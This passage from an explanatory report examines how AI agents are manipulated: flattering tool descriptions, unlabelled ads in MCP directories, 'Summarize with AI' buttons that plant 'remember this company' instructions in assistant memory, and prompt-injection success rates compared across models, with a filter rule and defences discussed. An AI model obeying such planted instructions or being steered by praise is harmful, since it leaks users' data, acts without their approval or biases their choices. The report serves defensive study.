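These models date from 2025, and their preferences can change quickly. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's preference switched from the bottom row to the top. A filter that corrected for the old preference would have made the new one worse.

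Wording matters too. Wang (2026), in *Advertising to Agents*, had two small OpenAI models choose between pairs of tools, as an agent does when it picks from an MCP directory. Adding four kinds of empty praise, such as "A world-class weather forecast tool", raised a tool's share of choices by 44 percentage points with GPT-5.4-nano and 43 with GPT-5.4-mini. For nano, one superlative did about as well as a specification that someone could check. (These results are provisional, because independent raters had not finished checking the phrases.)

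Praise could also lead nano to choose a tool that couldn't do the job. In one test, the task involved a 300-megabyte file, and the tools had limits of 5 megabytes and 2 gigabytes. Nano chose the 5-megabyte tool in half of the trials without praise and in 80% when that tool's description included praise. Praise never made either model choose a tool that lacked the needed region or language.

In Wang's tests, one filter worked well by replacing sellers' descriptions with fixed fields for each tool's capabilities and limits, so it didn't need to recognise manipulation. On tasks with numeric limits, this raised nano's correct choices from 49% to 88%. A warning in the model's instructions that some tools were commercial partners affected only one of five models. Fixed fields would work only if the directory verified them, since sellers could enter false limits.

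Longer reasoning may not protect an agent either. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) tested six leading models on nudges, which are page features that steer a choice without removing any options. Reasoning made the models less influenced by default settings but more influenced by social cues. *Nudging Decision Models* (2026) found that nudges also work on models that pick from a set of options without writing any text.

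### Would operators label their ads?

Pouryousef and colleagues propose adding a standard ad label to MCP. It would identify the item as paid and list the advertiser, the reason the server selected the item, the commercial relationship, and the link's destination. The label would be sent as structured data alongside the item, so the agent's software could display it even if the model left it out of its answer. A filter could use the label to remove ads without interpreting any text.

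Operators have good reasons not to label their ads. In Wang's exploratory tests, a "Sponsored" label lowered the share of choices going to a heavily promoted tool by 26 to 34 percentage points in four of five models. An operator who labelled ads honestly would lose business to one who didn't, and the label would also make the ads easy to block.

MCP already has an optional label for tools that only read information. Using it has almost no downside for an operator, and the census counts suggest that at least 26% of tools do. Fewer tools would probably carry an ad label without some pressure on operators.

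*Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) points out that companies that make agents have little incentive to show other companies' ads, especially if they sell their own. It suggests either a rule requiring agents to carry those ads, like the rules that require broadcasters to carry certain channels, or an agreement to share the revenue. Without one of these, an agent's maker could use the new label to remove competitors' ads and keep its own, which would give operators another reason not to use the label.

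Directories may have the most leverage, because they can refuse to list a server. A directory could require the label and look for affiliate parameters in supposedly unpaid results. That check would miss many redirects on the operator's own host. Regulators could add pressure, since American and European rules already require advertisers to disclose ads to people. But enforcing those rules against hundreds of small operators would be slow.

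### Recommendations planted in memory

Many assistants can remember facts and preferences between conversations. In February, Microsoft (2026) reported that companies were using this feature to promote themselves through "Summarize with AI" buttons. Such a button opens the user's assistant with a prefilled request for a summary, along with an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source.

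Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers found 50 different requests of this kind in links sent by e-mail. They came from 31 legitimate companies in fields including health, finance and law. One of the companies sold security products. Free tools, marketed as a "growth hack", make the buttons easy to add.

Microsoft sells an assistant and the security software it recommends for finding these links. Its report also doesn't show how many people clicked or how often the instruction worked. Microsoft reports that success varied between assistants and that some attempts no longer worked on its own assistant, Copilot. In *Manipulating AI Summarization Features*, Schneier (2026) compares the practice to search-engine optimisation and expects it to become "big business".

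Of all the manipulation aimed at agents, this looks the most like a web ad to a filter. The instruction is in a link on a page, and a hiding rule can match it:

`##a[href*="chatgpt.com/?q="][href*="remember"]`

The rule hides any link that opens ChatGPT with a request containing "remember", so it would also hide a study site's button for asking ChatGPT to help a student remember a chapter. It would miss one of Microsoft's examples, which uses "memory" instead. Microsoft suggests searching for a longer set of words, including "future" and "cite", which would catch more planted instructions but also more innocent links.

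Timing matters more here than with ads. A new rule protects people from the next ad, but it doesn't help someone who clicked the button last week, because the instruction stays in the assistant's memory until the user deletes it. Microsoft notes that most assistants let people view their stored memories, but few people will look if the recommendations seem reasonable.

### How often does prompt injection succeed?

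Prompt injection can do more damage than a biased recommendation, because it can make an agent send data or take actions that its user never asked for. Developers now publish some test results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. In the table, VentureBeat is the source for Claude Opus 4.6, The Decoder for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, and Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, for OpenAI's model:

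| Model | Test | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding, 200 attempts | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a screen, one attempt, no safeguards | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a screen, by the 200th attempt, no safeguards | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a screen, by the 200th attempt, with safeguards | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan benchmark, 15 attempts | 5.5% |
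| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark, 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browsing, 129 scenarios | 0% |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI's test of instructions in outside material | About 2.9% |

Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and Opus 5 in July, and OpenAI published its figure in October. The last row assumes that OpenAI's score of 97.13% is the share of attacks the model resisted.

Agents have become harder to hijack, but an attacker's odds still depend heavily on the number of attempts, and an attacker who can plant text on many pages gets many. If each attempt on Opus 4.6 had an independent 17.8% chance of success, an attacker would almost certainly succeed within 200 attempts. The measured success rate within 200 attempts was 78.6%, so the model must have resisted every attempt in some scenarios and failed easily in others.

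Zero successful attacks in 129 scenarios is an excellent result, but it doesn't rule out successful attacks. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of real situations, the result would be consistent with a true attack success rate of up to about 2.3%. Real attackers will also look for situations that the test left out.

Nobody can rank the companies from these figures, because the figures come from different tests. VentureBeat compared four developers' safety documents in 2026 and found that Anthropic used an outside benchmark as well as its own browser test, while OpenAI relied on an internal benchmark. A public attack competition described by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) is a step towards a shared test. The paper's authors include staff from the British and American governments' AI testing bodies and from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

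Some experts doubt that better models will ever completely solve prompt injection. According to SuperAlign, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has warned that current models can't reliably separate data from instructions. The Decoder reports that in the December before Opus 5 appeared, OpenAI also said the problem may never be fully solved.

### Filtering the text or limiting the agent

A developer can filter the text an agent reads or limit what the agent can do. A text filter lets the agent keep all its abilities, but the filter's mistakes add up over a long task. Suppose the filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless pages and an agent reads 50 pages to plan a holiday. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. With a false positive rate of 0.1%, that chance is about 5%.

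The published attack figures don't include the harmless tasks that the safeguards stopped, so they show only the benefit of filtering. For misuse, which is a different problem, Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics, but gave undesirable responses to single-message harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models did.

Limits on actions work even if the agent follows the planted text. An agent that can read e-mail but not send it can't forward a password by e-mail, however persuasive the instruction, but it also can't send the replies its owner wants. A narrower limit might allow payments only to one airline and only up to £200. The agent can also ask for approval before each risky step, though people who get dozens of these requests may stop reading them.

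The MCP census suggests that an agent limited to read-only tools would lose roughly half of all tools. Pouryousef and colleagues set this limit on their own software, which excluded 32% of the 1.18 million tools because they could change something and another 16% because it was unclear from their labels and names whether they could. A third of the excluded tools were therefore ruled out only for lack of information. The agent wouldn't necessarily lose half of its tasks, since many tasks involve only reading.

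An agent limited to read-only tools can still leak private details, because it fills in a tool's inputs from the conversation and sends them to a server even for a lookup. The server's operator also assigns the read-only label, so a dishonest operator could put it on any tool.

Developers are combining the methods. ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card* quotes Boris Cherny of Anthropic as saying that attacks on Opus 5 succeed about 0% of the time with three layers of defense. The layers are the model's training, detectors for injected instructions, and Auto Mode, a setting in Anthropic's coding agent that lets software decide which actions can go ahead without the user's approval. Cherny's figure doesn't show how much each layer contributes.

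Opus 5's browser result is some evidence against the prediction that restricting agents will prevent more harm than recognising malicious text. If a model almost never obeys planted instructions, limiting its permissions can prevent little additional harm. But this doesn't settle the question, because no test here compared the two methods on the same tasks. Opus 4.6 was itself less resistant, and its safeguards reduced successful attacks by only about a quarter after 200 attempts.

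Permission limits do almost nothing against advertising. A user who lets an agent spend up to £100 on headphones has already approved the purchase, and the agent stays within that limit whether it buys the best pair or the one with the most flattering description.
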